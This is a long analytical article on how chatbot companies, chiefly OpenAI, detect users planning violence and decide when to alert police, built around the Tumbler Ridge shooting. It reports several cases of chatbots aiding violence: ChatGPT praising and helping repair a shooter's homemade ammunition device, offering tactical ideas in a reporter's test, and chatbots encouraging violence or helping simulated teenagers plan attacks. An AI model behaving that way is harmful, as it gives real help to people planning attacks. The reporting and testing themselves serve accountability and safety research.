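The police probably knew more. Asked whether investigators had seen the conversations, Staff Sergeant Kris Clark of the RCMP said they had used every available legal process to get information from digital platforms, and that every company they had asked had complied. He did not explicitly confirm that they had seen the conversations, but they very likely obtained the logs.

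Mother Jones published a further report on 19 November, which Owen (2026) summarized for The Canadian Press in *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'*. In September 2025, Van Rootselaar uploaded a picture of an ammunition device she had 3D-printed and decorated with the name "Jess". ChatGPT reportedly called it "super cute" and later helped her with a fault in it. Follman again relied on several unnamed sources, and OpenAI did not immediately comment. Sharma called the exchange "deeply disturbing" and repeated her call for stronger regulation.

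This report is in some ways more troubling than the September one. The violent scenarios could in principle pass for fiction, but a photograph of a homemade gun accessory shows that the user has made a real object. Software with no other information about the user may classify the photograph as a hobbyist's harmless printing project, since many people own guns and tinker with them. Someone who had read the June conversations would have viewed it very differently. OpenAI had banned the user but had no working way to connect what its reviewers knew about her with what she uploaded three months later.

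### The days after the shooting

OpenAI had arranged both of its February meetings with the British Columbia government before the attack. The first was at about 1:30 p.m. on 10 February with Rick Glumac, the province's minister of state for AI, according to a Canadian Press report carried by the radio station CJME. The RCMP had received the first call from the school about ten minutes earlier and had not yet announced an active shooter, so OpenAI's representatives could hardly have mentioned Van Rootselaar's account at that meeting.

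The next day, Eby's principal secretary, Meghan Sali, met OpenAI's representatives a couple of hours after the police had named Van Rootselaar. The premier said they revealed nothing of concern. By then, OpenAI could have searched its records for the name and found an account it had banned for violent content.

It is not publicly known whether anyone had done so. The people in the meeting had come to discuss a possible office, and they may have known nothing, since the news had only a couple of hours to get from investigators to staff who deal with governments. If they did know, they met with the premier's office the day after a school massacre and did not share what they knew.

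OpenAI sent its 12 February request for an RCMP contact to Sali. The request reached the province's director of policing, who connected the company with the police, according to the provincial statement published by Global News. Mother Jones reported in April that the CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, had also dated the company's first contact with the RCMP to two days after the attack. O'Leary did not say when the second account was discovered, so the company and the police may have discussed it in this first contact or a little later.

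OpenAI later said it had "proactively" contacted the RCMP. That is fair in that the police are not known to have asked first. But the company made contact a day after the shooter's name became public, when she was dead and a search of her devices might well have led investigators to ChatGPT anyway. "The time frame is what makes me angry," Eby said.

OpenAI has a decent defense for not telling the province that it might have evidence. Evidence in a murder investigation should go to the police, and a company that briefed politicians first would have deserved criticism too. But because OpenAI asked the premier's office for a police contact without saying why, the government learned about the ban from a newspaper eight days later. After the Journal's story, Eby said in a B.C. government statement (2026) that the police were seeking orders to preserve any evidence held by AI companies and social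 media platforms.

### Apologies and unanswered questions

During a conference call in March with Eby, O'Leary and Darryl Krakowka, the mayor of Tumbler Ridge, Altman agreed to apologize. CJDC-TV reported that Eby called the conversation "tough" and said Altman had also promised to help develop recommendations for mandatory reporting. In the same week, the province's chief coroner announced that an inquest into the shootings would consider the role of AI, according to another CJME report.

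Altman apologized in a letter in April, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" to the banned account. Eby replied that the apology was "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", Fortune (2026) reported. The first group of families sued in federal court the following week.

Altman's sentence went further than O'Leary's letter, which had explained the decision without apologizing for it. But it did not explain how OpenAI had reached the decision, or what the employees who wanted to call the police had seen that others had not. When British Columbia announced its legal plans in July, OpenAI said it had "zero tolerance" for the use of its tools in violence and had strengthened its safeguards, according to The Standard's *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting*. In September, Kwon said he thought about Tumbler Ridge and its victims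 every day, and that staff on these teams know they may have to make a decision "they'll think about for the rest of their lives".

OpenAI has resisted several attempts to obtain its records. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered it to produce documents for an investigation, and in October the company asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). In California, it argued that the chat logs should stay sealed because of British Columbia's privacy law, the RCMP investigation and a US law on stored communications. Corley was not persuaded, noting that the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it.

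OpenAI may be fighting such orders because users tell ChatGPT private things and it doesn't want to make it easy for courts and regulators to demand them. That would be a respectable reason, but the user here is dead, and the dispute is also about OpenAI's own conduct.

The logs due on 8 December should include what Van Rootselaar wrote before the ban and how ChatGPT replied. If the messages are dated, readers can separate what the reviewers could have seen in June from what came later. The logs won't include what OpenAI's employees wrote to one another about the chats. The public will probably have to wait for internal documents or testimony in the lawsuits or at the coroner's inquest to learn that.

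## How does a chatbot company find dangerous conversations?

OpenAI's staff read Jesse Van Rootselaar's conversations in June 2025 because software had flagged her account out of hundreds of millions. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which OpenAI published eleven weeks after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, explains how this works. It covers everything from ChatGPT's refusals to the investigations that can end in a call to the police. It contains no numbers, so outsiders can't tell from it how many conversations the software flags or how often those flags are wrong.

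### From refusal to investigation

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could help someone commit violence. The chatbot should still answer historical or factual questions about violence, leaving out operational details where necessary. OpenAI does not claim that a refusal alerts its staff.

Separate software examines what users write and how they behave. It includes classifiers, programs that score how likely text is to belong to a category, such as planning violence. OpenAI also uses blocklists and reasoning models, language models that work through a problem step by step. Hash-matching compares uploaded files with known ones. It can catch a copy of a known video, but not a photograph that someone has just taken, like the one Van Rootselaar reportedly uploaded in September 2025.

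Trained employees review flagged exchanges along with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behavior. OpenAI says it uses human reviewers because software may pick up a signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance". The reviewers can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on. A ban is supposed to cover the user's other accounts and prevent the user from opening new ones, but this failed with Van Rootselaar. Users can appeal.

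If a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates further and assesses the overall risk using structured criteria. Only a limited number of cases reach this stage.

Some of these stages may not have existed in June 2025. A policy that OpenAI published that August, which Mother Jones quoted, described a simpler process in which the company sent conversations of users who were planning to harm others to "specialized pipelines", where a small team reviewed them. So software was already selecting conversations for people to review by August, but the structured criteria may be newer.

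AutoInvestigator, the alert channel that OpenAI created after the Las Vegas explosion, carries alerts from the company's software to its staff. A member of the company's investigations team described it to The New York Times in October 2025, four months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. According to the article, which The Star reprinted, an automated system assesses users' activity and sends an alert when someone seems to be "moving into more frightening territory". It sounds as if the system follows users over time and looks for a change for the worse, though the employee may only have been speaking loosely.

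This process largely excludes conversations on ChatGPT's business plans, which more than nine million people use. The plans' terms mostly keep the content away from OpenAI. The company reserves the right to monitor those accounts for safety, but an industry source told Mother Jones that they were often "a total blind spot". A threat-assessment specialist who had seen half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots told the magazine that most concerned possible violence at work.

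### Two different detection problems

Matthew Livelsberger, the Las Vegas bomber, asked a few factual questions and never said he wanted to hurt anyone in the ones that reporters have quoted. A classifier trained on violent language would have had little to detect. A blocklist might have flagged the name of an explosive product, but it would also have flagged every target shooter who asked about it. Only the combination of questions was really suspicious, so the software would have had to assess the whole session.

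He died five days after the session, so someone would also have had to read the flag, work out who he was and decide what to do in that time, over the New Year holiday. A system that looks for users whose conversations are getting more worrying might not have helped either, unless it had his earlier ChatGPT history to compare.

Van Rootselaar's conversations were much easier to notice. She wrote about gun violence for days, and OpenAI's abuse detection flagged her account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to Fortune (2026). Deciding whether she meant it was harder, because someone writing a crime novel may also spend days on a shooting and may want realistic details.

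OpenAI could have made its software more sensitive to questions like Livelsberger's, but it would then have flagged many more gun owners and fireworks buyers. The change would not have helped the reviewers who were arguing about Van Rootselaar, because they already had the flag and needed better evidence of what she intended.

OpenAI has more experience with scams, cyberattacks and influence campaigns than with threats of violence. In an October 2025 report with case studies of those activities, it wrote that it focuses on "patterns of threat actor behavior" instead of isolated interactions, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. A network tends to repeat the same behavior across many accounts, while a lone attacker may use a single account for an hour.

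### Does a conversation reveal more than a search?

Tim Marple, who worked on investigations at OpenAI and earlier worked at Google, thinks chatbot conversations are in some ways easier to judge than searches. He told the Times that a search for "how to bomb" is "extremely cryptic", while a conversation contains much more content. People explain themselves to chatbots, answer follow-up questions, and mention their plans or moods.

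Van Rootselaar's case supports him. Some of the employees who read her chats reportedly concluded that she intended real violence, which they could hardly have done from a list of search terms. Livelsberger used ChatGPT much like a search engine and said almost nothing about himself, so his case is weaker support.

Marple also described harmless conversations that can look dangerous. Some people write fiction or act out fantasies, and some researchers invent credible threats to see how a chatbot will respond. If a company wrongly treats these users or conversations as dangerous, they are false positives. The researchers pose a problem for OpenAI because good software should flag a convincing imitation of someone planning to kill.

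Even a capable model raises many false alarms, according to a study of real chat logs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 users who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families linked to chatbots. The researchers used one of Google's Gemini models to label each message, with the three preceding messages as context. Two of the researchers then read all 133 messages that the model had labeled as a user expressing violent thoughts, and they agreed with the label on 82. For suicidal thoughts, they agreed on 69 of 81.

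The model had therefore been wrong in 38% of its flags for violence, although the team had repeatedly revised its instructions, partly to help it recognize roleplay. The team had also used a strict cutoff, counting a message only if the model scored it at least nine out of ten. They checked only a small sample of the messages the model hadn't flagged, so it may have missed many violent ones. The team wanted to describe the logs, and a company building a monitoring tool could give the model far more context. The model made only 51 mistakes in nearly 400,000 messages, but they were a large share of its flags because real expressions of violence were so rare.

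### Why most flags would be false

Real attackers are rare, which is a bigger problem for a company with hundreds of millions of users. The base rate is the share of all users who are planning violence, before anyone considers the evidence about a particular person. The following example shows its effect, using the 800 million weekly users that the Times reported and invented values for every other input.

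Suppose a chatbot has 800 million users and one in a million, or 800 people, is planning an attack. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 720 people who are planning attacks and about 800,000 who are not. Only about one in 1,100 flagged users would be planning an attack.

Human reviewers then read all the flagged conversations. If they clear 99.9% of the false flags and keep 80% of the true ones, 576 true flags and 800 false ones remain. About four in ten people still flagged are dangerous, a much higher share than before the review. But the company has missed 224 of the 800 attackers, 80 because the classifier never flagged them and 144 because a reviewer dismissed them.

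The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | True flags | False flags | True cases after review | False cases after review | True share of remaining cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 720 | 800,000 | 576 | 800 | 42% |
| Classifier catches 99% of attackers, up from 90% | 792 | 800,000 | 634 | 800 | 44% |
| Classifier wrongly flags 0.01% of other users, down from 0.1% | 720 | 80,000 | 576 | 80 | 88% |
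| Reviewers clear 99% of false flags, down from 99.9% | 720 | 800,000 | 576 | 8,000 | 7% |
| One user in 10 million is planning an attack | 72 | 800,000 | 58 | 800 | 7% |

The rate of wrong flags matters most. Cutting it by 90% spares reviewers from checking 720,000 harmless people and makes the final list twice as reliable. A classifier that catches nearly every attacker adds only 58 true cases to the list and barely changes its reliability. The reviewers' skill at clearing harmless users affects the final list as much as the rate of wrong flags does, but it doesn't reduce how much they have to read. If each flag took five minutes to review (another invented number), 800,000 flags would take about 67,000 hours.

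A company can reduce wrong flags by requiring a higher score before the classifier raises a flag, but it will usually miss more real attackers as a result. If a stricter cutoff reduced wrong flags to 0.01% and also reduced the share of attackers caught from 90% to 60%, the list after review would contain 384 true cases and 80 false ones. False cases would make up a much smaller share of the list, but 192 true cases from the original list would be missing.

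The example probably overstates the reviewers' accuracy. They would never see most of the obviously harmless users, and the conversations they did see would include the most convincing fiction and the darkest fantasies. Clearing 99.9% of those correctly would be remarkable. Lior, a law professor at Drexel University who studies liability for AI, points out in *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* that predicting violence is hard even for trained mental-health professionals, and that the moderators who read flagged content are not clinicians.

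The example gives each user one chance to be flagged, but people send ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion queries a day. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless queries instead of 0.1% of harmless users, it would produce about 2.5 million false flags a day, more than any team could read. A real system would have to be far more selective, or combine many weak signals about an account before sending it to a human reviewer.

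A person with direct knowledge of OpenAI's safety work told Mother Jones that flagged accounts are a tiny fraction of overall activity. That is only partly reassuring, because the 800,000 false flags in the example also come from a tiny fraction of users.

### Long conversations

Reading more of each conversation can reduce both kinds of error, because the context may show whether a user is writing a novel or planning an attack. But safeguards have often judged messages one at a time. *PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026), a study of people who manipulate chatbots over several messages, criticizes current guardrails for this.

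OpenAI acknowledged a related problem in August 2025, writing that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. The following spring, it described a fix. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a specially trained model now writes "safety summaries", short notes about worrying things a user said earlier, which ChatGPT can consult in later conversations. OpenAI says it keeps the summaries for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns.

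The company tested the changes on conversations that imitated high-risk situations. When the danger emerged over one long conversation, ChatGPT gave safe responses 16% more often in cases of harm to others and 50% more often in cases of suicide and self-harm. In a test across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, the improvements were 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm.

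These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates. An improvement of 52% could mean going from 10 safe responses in 100 to about 15, or from 50 to 76. OpenAI also measured how ChatGPT answered, not whether the company's software would have alerted a reviewer. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken summary could make ChatGPT respond more cautiously to a harmless person in a later conversation.

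Outside tests suggest that the improvements were badly needed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN tested ten popular chatbots in November and December 2025. The testers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. Eight of the chatbots were willing to help, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time, and only Claude reliably discouraged the supposed attackers.

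Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that the chatbot DeepSeek ended one conversation about choosing a rifle by wishing the user "Happy (and safe) shooting!" Gizmodo found the results eyebrow-raising but limited in scope and statistical rigor. That seems fair, since eighteen scripts can show that a chatbot sometimes fails badly but not how often it would fail with real users. The companies may also have changed their models since.

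A reporter's test for Mother Jones (2026), published in May, was closer to how a secretive attacker might behave. He never told ChatGPT that he planned to commit murder, but he hinted at it strongly and mentioned earlier massacres. ChatGPT gave him encouragement and tactical ideas before it eventually stopped cooperating. In an earlier test, ChatGPT gave him a detailed answer to an innocent-sounding question about rifle upkeep. Many gun owners could have asked the same question, so that test is weaker evidence of how well ChatGPT recognizes danger.

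None of these testers could see whether a company had flagged their conversations. A chatbot can give a terrible answer while other software flags the conversation, or refuse without anyone at the company finding out. To test detection as well as refusal, a researcher would need the company to disclose which test accounts it had flagged.

Moore and colleagues studied unscripted conversations between chatbots and real users. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases. The paper's introduction and a chart put encouragement at a third of cases, but the main text gives 17% for encouraging or facilitating violence. The 17% may be a mistake, since it is so close to the figure for discouragement. The sample is small and unusual, and most of the chats were with GPT-4o, an older model. But some people who told a chatbot that they wanted to hurt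 others received support for the idea.

### Flags in the Florida State and Gavalas cases

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. The accused, a student named Phoenix Ikner, had used ChatGPT extensively. A local television station obtained his conversations from prosecutors and reported that they included suicidal thoughts, questions about what happens to school shooters in court, and a question about when the student union was busiest. He asked practical questions, as Livelsberger had, but kept asking them until minutes before the attack, and he returned repeatedly to violence, as Van Rootselaar had.

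Madison Askins, who was injured in the shooting, is suing OpenAI. Her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT "failed to connect the dots" and never escalated the conversations for human review. She may be right, but she seems to be inferring this from the chats and the lack of intervention. Her claim is consistent with OpenAI's statement that it identified the shooter's account after learning of the attack. That suggests its investigators weren't already watching him. As with Livelsberger, an automated system could have flagged the conversations without anyone reading the flag.

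The family of one of the dead argues that the threat was clear "cumulatively", over hundreds of chats, and that ChatGPT could recall earlier conversations with Ikner, CyberScoop reported. Askins' lawyers also describe the memory feature, which lets ChatGPT tailor its answers to what a user has said before. The feature is strong evidence against any claim that connecting separate conversations was technically impossible in 2025, but it doesn't prove that threat-detection software had access to the same memory or could have used it well. According to a lawsuit reported by PBS, ChatGPT should have had guardrails to alert someone that the police might need to investigate.

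OpenAI is asking the court to dismiss one of the Florida suits, arguing that it could not have known what the shooter planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A lawsuit quotes selected messages, which makes the plan look more obvious than it would have at the time. By Askins' own account, Ikner also asked for help with homework, workouts, clothes and relationships. Even so, suicidal thoughts, an interest in school shooters and a question about crowds on his own campus form a more specific pattern than anything reported from Livelsberger's session. A system that examined Ikner's whole ChatGPT account should have had a reasonable chance of noticing that pattern.

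In May 2025 a teenage boy in Finland stabbed three girls at his school after using ChatGPT for nearly four months to prepare, Mother Jones wrote, citing a CNN report on court documents. He made hundreds of queries, some about mass killings and hiding evidence. OpenAI has not commented publicly on the case, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI flagged any of them.

A lawsuit by Jonathan Gavalas's father alleges that Google flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content but did not restrict it, as Lior reports. The flags concerned self-harm and violence, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*, a summary of the case. Gavalas, a Florida man, killed himself on 2 October 2025 after becoming attached to Google's chatbot, Gemini. The lawsuit also alleges that Gemini sent him on delusional missions, and that during one of them he was armed and close to carrying out a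 mass-casualty attack near Miami's airport.

Google has not accepted this version. In *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit*, the company said it was reviewing all the claims, that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI, and that its models generally do well in such conversations but "are not perfect".

Even if the number is right, its significance depends on what a flag did at Google. A "sensitive query" label might send a conversation to a reviewer, or it might only make Gemini answer more carefully. In the second case, all 38 flags could have worked as designed without any employee reading the conversations. Google would then have had a record of a man in serious trouble but no procedure for using it. Counting the flags on each account could have brought him to someone's attention, but it would also have picked out many people who talk to a chatbot about their depression every day and are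 no danger to anyone else.

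## When does a chatbot company call the police?

OpenAI says it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. This threshold is worded much as it was in June 2025, when the company decided that Jesse Van Rootselaar's account did not meet it. But OpenAI has since changed how it applies the threshold, and it says it would refer the same account to the police today.

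### Before the two attacks

Tim Marple worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, according to Bond. He told The New York Times, in the article that The Star reprinted, that the team contacted law enforcement mainly about child-exploitation material while he was there. US federal law requires companies to report that material, so OpenAI did not have to decide whether a case was serious enough to report, but it had to write its own rule for threats of violence.

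Reports of child exploitation are still far more common than any other kind. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company sent 126,597 of them in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American nonprofit that passes them to the police.

Other referrals used to be rare. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year, according to Inshorts' short summary, *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*. At one meeting, some employees wanted to alert the authorities more often, while the legal team argued for users' privacy. The 15 to 30 cases clearly don't include child-exploitation reports, but it's uncertain what the Journal's sources were counting.

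Marple thinks OpenAI also held back because a referral can expose what ChatGPT wrote as well as what the user wrote. He told the Times that the company was reluctant to volunteer evidence that might reflect poorly on its technology. In a discussion of a mass shooting, he said, the chatbot might be supplying "strategically valuable, illustrative scenarios".

A recent Brazilian case offers slight support for this. A lawyer for a man whom OpenAI had reported complained that investigators received only his client's queries, without ChatGPT's replies, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). A defense lawyer has his own reasons to say so, and a company might leave out the replies simply to disclose as little as possible. Nothing public shows that embarrassment influenced the decision about Van Rootselaar, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer,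 has denied that public relations did. Still, the police can't judge a conversation properly without the chatbot's replies.

### How the threshold changed

The wording of OpenAI's June 2025 threshold for referring cases to police is known only from what the company said after the attack. O'Leary wrote that it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". That August, two months after the ban, OpenAI told users in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it "may refer" a case if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. By April 2026, OpenAI had dropped the "may" and wrote that in such cases "we notify law enforcement".

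The more important change is that the revised criteria let reviewers refer a user who has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. This should make a real difference, because someone planning a murder has no particular reason to tell a chatbot where and when it will happen. Mental-health and behavioral experts also help reviewers with difficult cases.

The revision also makes it hard to know what OpenAI means by "imminent". Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after the ban, and nobody has reported that in June she gave a date for an attack. If OpenAI would refer her account today, it can't be using "imminent" to mean only days away. The company may mean that reviewers can't rule out an attack soon, which is a much lower standard. OpenAI's April post mentions structured criteria for rating risk but does not list them.

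In August 2025 OpenAI also said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. That policy is defensible for users who are a danger only to themselves, but it is harder to apply to someone like Phoenix Ikner, the accused Florida State University gunman, who reportedly wrote about suicide and also asked about school shooters.

OpenAI has not said when it revised the criteria, though Global News asked for the exact date. O'Leary wrote that the company had brought in experts "several months ago" to help refine the criteria, but did not say when reviewers began using the new version. The August 2025 post mentions neither the experts nor the more flexible criteria, so the change probably came later, in the fall or winter.

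The date matters because Van Rootselaar was alive until 10 February 2026. If reviewers were using the revised criteria before then, OpenAI had a closed case that it would have referred to police under those criteria. Nobody is known to have reopened it. Rechecking old bans for violence whenever the rules change seems like an obvious precaution, and it would take far less work than monitoring new conversations because staff have already read the old ones.

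### The two tests applied to the two cases

| | Livelsberger, December 2024 | Van Rootselaar, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the conversations reportedly contained | Practical questions about explosives, guns and an anonymous phone | Scenarios of gun violence over several days |
| Earlier test: credible and imminent planning | Almost certainly no referral | No referral, as OpenAI decided at the time |
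| Revised test: imminent and credible risk, even without a stated target, means and timing | Probably no referral | Referral, by OpenAI's own account |

The revised test doesn't help much with the Las Vegas bombing. OpenAI no longer requires a user to name a target or a date, but its reviewers still need some reason to believe that the user might attack somebody. Van Rootselaar wrote at length about violence, though the reviewers didn't find a credible, imminent plan. Livelsberger asked about the means of an attack but, in the questions made public, never mentioned wanting to hurt anyone.

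A behavioral expert who read the whole session could reasonably have disagreed and seen a potential risk of violence in the combination, because an anonymous phone has no obvious place in a day of target shooting. The expert would then have needed to know more about him. Sean Zadig, the chief information security officer at Yahoo, told the Times that judging the urgency of a threat involves researching where the user lives, what they have posted elsewhere and whether they seem to have the means to act.

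That research might have shown that the user was a serving Special Forces soldier in Colorado. A reviewer could have found that alarming, because such a man would know how to carry out an attack, or reassuring, because he might have an innocent interest in explosives and guns. Either way, the reviewer would have been far from finding an imminent and credible risk. A ban seems more likely than a referral, since OpenAI's rules already prohibited using ChatGPT to develop weapons. The unpublished part of the log could change this judgment, especially if he told ChatGPT anything about his mood or his reasons.

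OpenAI's answer for Tumbler Ridge also warrants some caution, because the company gave it sixteen days after the attack, in a letter to a government that was threatening to regulate it. It could hardly have said that it would make the same decision again. A better check would be to mix the June conversations with similar ones from users who never hurt anyone, and have reviewers apply the revised test without knowing which is which. If they referred Van Rootselaar along with half of the others, the test would catch her but also produce many false positives.

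### What OpenAI promised Canada

In the letter of 26 February, O'Leary promised that OpenAI would keep strengthening its referral criteria with the Canadian government and be transparent about its reports to the police. It would set up direct contacts with Canadian law enforcement. ChatGPT would point users in distress to help in their own country or region. OpenAI would get better at catching banned users who return, give priority to the most dangerous of them, and periodically check the thresholds at which its software flags violent activity. It also offered to work with the government and other companies on best practices for referrals.

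Premier David Eby of British Columbia called these commitments "cold comfort". Sam Altman agreed to more when he met Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, by video on 4 March. OpenAI would provide a detailed report on its new systems for identifying high-risk offenders, according to iPhone in Canada's *OpenAI Commits to Stronger AI Safety Standards for Canada* (2026).

OpenAI appears to have kept its promise about police contacts. The German broadcaster DW reported that the company said it had created a direct channel with the police. The change is modest but useful, because two days after the shooting OpenAI had to ask the premier's office how to reach the RCMP.

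OpenAI had already made part of its promise of local help in August 2025, when it wrote that it was adding local crisis resources in the United States and Europe and planned to expand to other markets. In April 2026 it said ChatGPT now showed users localized resources, though it didn't mention Canada.

OpenAI has done part of what it promised on transparency. In October it published a worldwide number of referrals, but no Canadian one. It also let outsiders examine its new protocols. Osman reported that Solomon had asked experts at the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body, to assess them. In April, Solomon said the institute had access to all the protocols and was working on a report, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

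It is harder to tell whether OpenAI has become better at catching banned users who return. In April it only restated the aim it already had when Van Rootselaar opened her second account, and it gave no figures for how often it succeeds. Outsiders also can't judge the promised checks on its automated thresholds unless the company publishes the results.

Solomon's most demanding request was for OpenAI to review a year of old flags and send the RCMP any cases that met the new standard. He said Altman had confirmed the review was under way, according to Tumbler RidgeLines' *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon*. OpenAI wouldn't comment on the request when Osman asked, so the evidence that the review had started is the minister's account of what Altman said.

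The size of the review is also unclear. Osman wrote that Solomon wanted another look at "every message" OpenAI had flagged, while Solomon's own statement referred to "previously flagged cases". A small team could get through the cases that employees had already read, which might number in the thousands, but software could easily flag millions of messages in a year. OpenAI could settle both questions by publishing how many old cases it reviewed and how many it then sent to the police.

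### How many referrals?

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. It said the referrals were making "a positive difference in disrupting violent plots".

If the Journal's figure of 15 to 30 cases a year is right and the two numbers cover the same kind of case, referrals have increased enormously. At the new rate, OpenAI would make 30 in about two weeks. The revised criteria could explain much of the increase, but so could a growing number of users, better detection or caution after the lawsuits. OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter, as Rijo pointed out.

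Rijo notes that OpenAI also did not break the total down by country or police agency, or separate threats against particular people from broader plots. It did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges, or how many users or conversations they came from. At the 800 million weekly users the Times reported, 200 referrals would be about one for every four million users.

The company linked to news reports about two cases, the one in Brazil and a cyberstalking case in Florida. The Florida case suggests that the total includes threats well short of a mass attack. OpenAI chose both examples, so they can't show what a typical referral is like. In the Brazilian case, OpenAI told the FBI, which forwarded the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

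It would be more useful to know how many accounts OpenAI banned for violence without telling the police.

The number of accounts OpenAI bans without a referral to police matters because Van Rootselaar's was one of them. Police could plausibly look at all of these cases if there are hundreds, but if there are tens of thousands, OpenAI is making many close decisions that nobody outside the company checks.

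OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. Each report is supposed to include anonymized examples, policy changes and "relevant data", but OpenAI will decide which findings are meaningful enough to share. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to any particular statistics, such as referrals by country or account bans.

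OpenAI separately publishes the number of emergency requests it receives. In these, police who already suspect someone ask for a user's data without a court order because a life is in danger. OpenAI received 10 emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. It received 28 in the first half of 2026, according to its transparency page.

That increase probably has little to do with Tumbler Ridge. Ordinary legal demands for account details, such as names and payment records, rose almost as steeply over the same period, from 224 to 620, and demands for conversations roughly doubled, from 75 to 146. The simplest explanation is that more police forces have learned to ask OpenAI for data. One disclosure out of 10 looks very low, but OpenAI doesn't explain the other nine. Some may have concerned people who had no account.

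### The limits of October 2026

In the same October announcement, OpenAI said new limits on what ChatGPT will discuss would begin rolling out within weeks. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and the people who committed them, even if the information is elsewhere online (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). It will not reconstruct an attack or compare in detail how much harm different attacks caused. Users can still ask about warning signs and the effects on victims and communities.

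Other limits depend on the user. If someone's recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more careful with information that person could misuse, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat if the user keeps returning to violence or the idea of badly hurting somebody. Constantin adds that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Teenagers will no longer get practical information about weapons and security systems, even if they show no sign of violent intent. OpenAI's software estimates who is under 18, and adults it misjudges can prove their age.

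OpenAI has also begun alerting some parents. Since July, parents who have linked their account to their teenager's get an alert if the company deactivates the teenager's account over violence, Constantin reported. A parent may be able to help in a case that falls short of a police referral, and a worried call from a parent is less frightening than a visit from officers. But the alert only works if the family has already linked the accounts, and a teenager who is hiding something has reason to avoid that.

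These measures fit Tumbler Ridge much better than Las Vegas. Van Rootselaar reportedly fantasized about mass killings, asked about past shootings and told ChatGPT that she was a minor, so almost every new limit could have applied to her. Livelsberger was 37, and none of his published questions concerned an earlier attack or a wish to hurt anyone, so he would probably have received much the same answers under the new limits.

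OpenAI's limits on questions about past attacks will also inconvenience historians, journalists and students, since they apply whatever the user's reason for asking. That seems acceptable as long as books and newspapers cover the same events. Unless a person follows up, a user whose chat is ended can carry on elsewhere, just as a banned user can.

### Anthropic, Google and Yahoo

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported two users to the police within about six weeks in 2026. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes both cases, relying on news reports. In August, a user claimed he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Later, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up a sheriff's office, and wrote the following night that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged her messages,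 and staff read them before the company reported her.

Brinsa complains that Anthropic's policies describe what the company may do, but not who decides, how quickly, or what threshold a case must meet. OpenAI has published more detail, though its key words are vague.

The two referrals don't reveal much about Anthropic's threshold, because both cases were clear-cut. Both users named a target and mentioned a gun, which would probably have met even OpenAI's earlier test. In the August case, Anthropic also had an obvious interest in protecting its own staff. Neither case resembles Van Rootselaar's, which divided OpenAI's reviewers in June 2025, so nobody outside Anthropic can say how the company would have handled it.

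The August case gives some idea of how quickly a company alerts the police. The user wrote on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic notified the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. That is nearly four days, a long time when a user says he already has a rifle and a target. A spokesperson said the safeguards had worked as intended. Livelsberger blew up the truck five days after his session with ChatGPT, so a referral at that pace would have left the police about a day to find him.

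Google is harder to compare because, even if the Gavalas lawsuit's claim about the 38 flags is true, the flags don't show what would lead Google to call the police.

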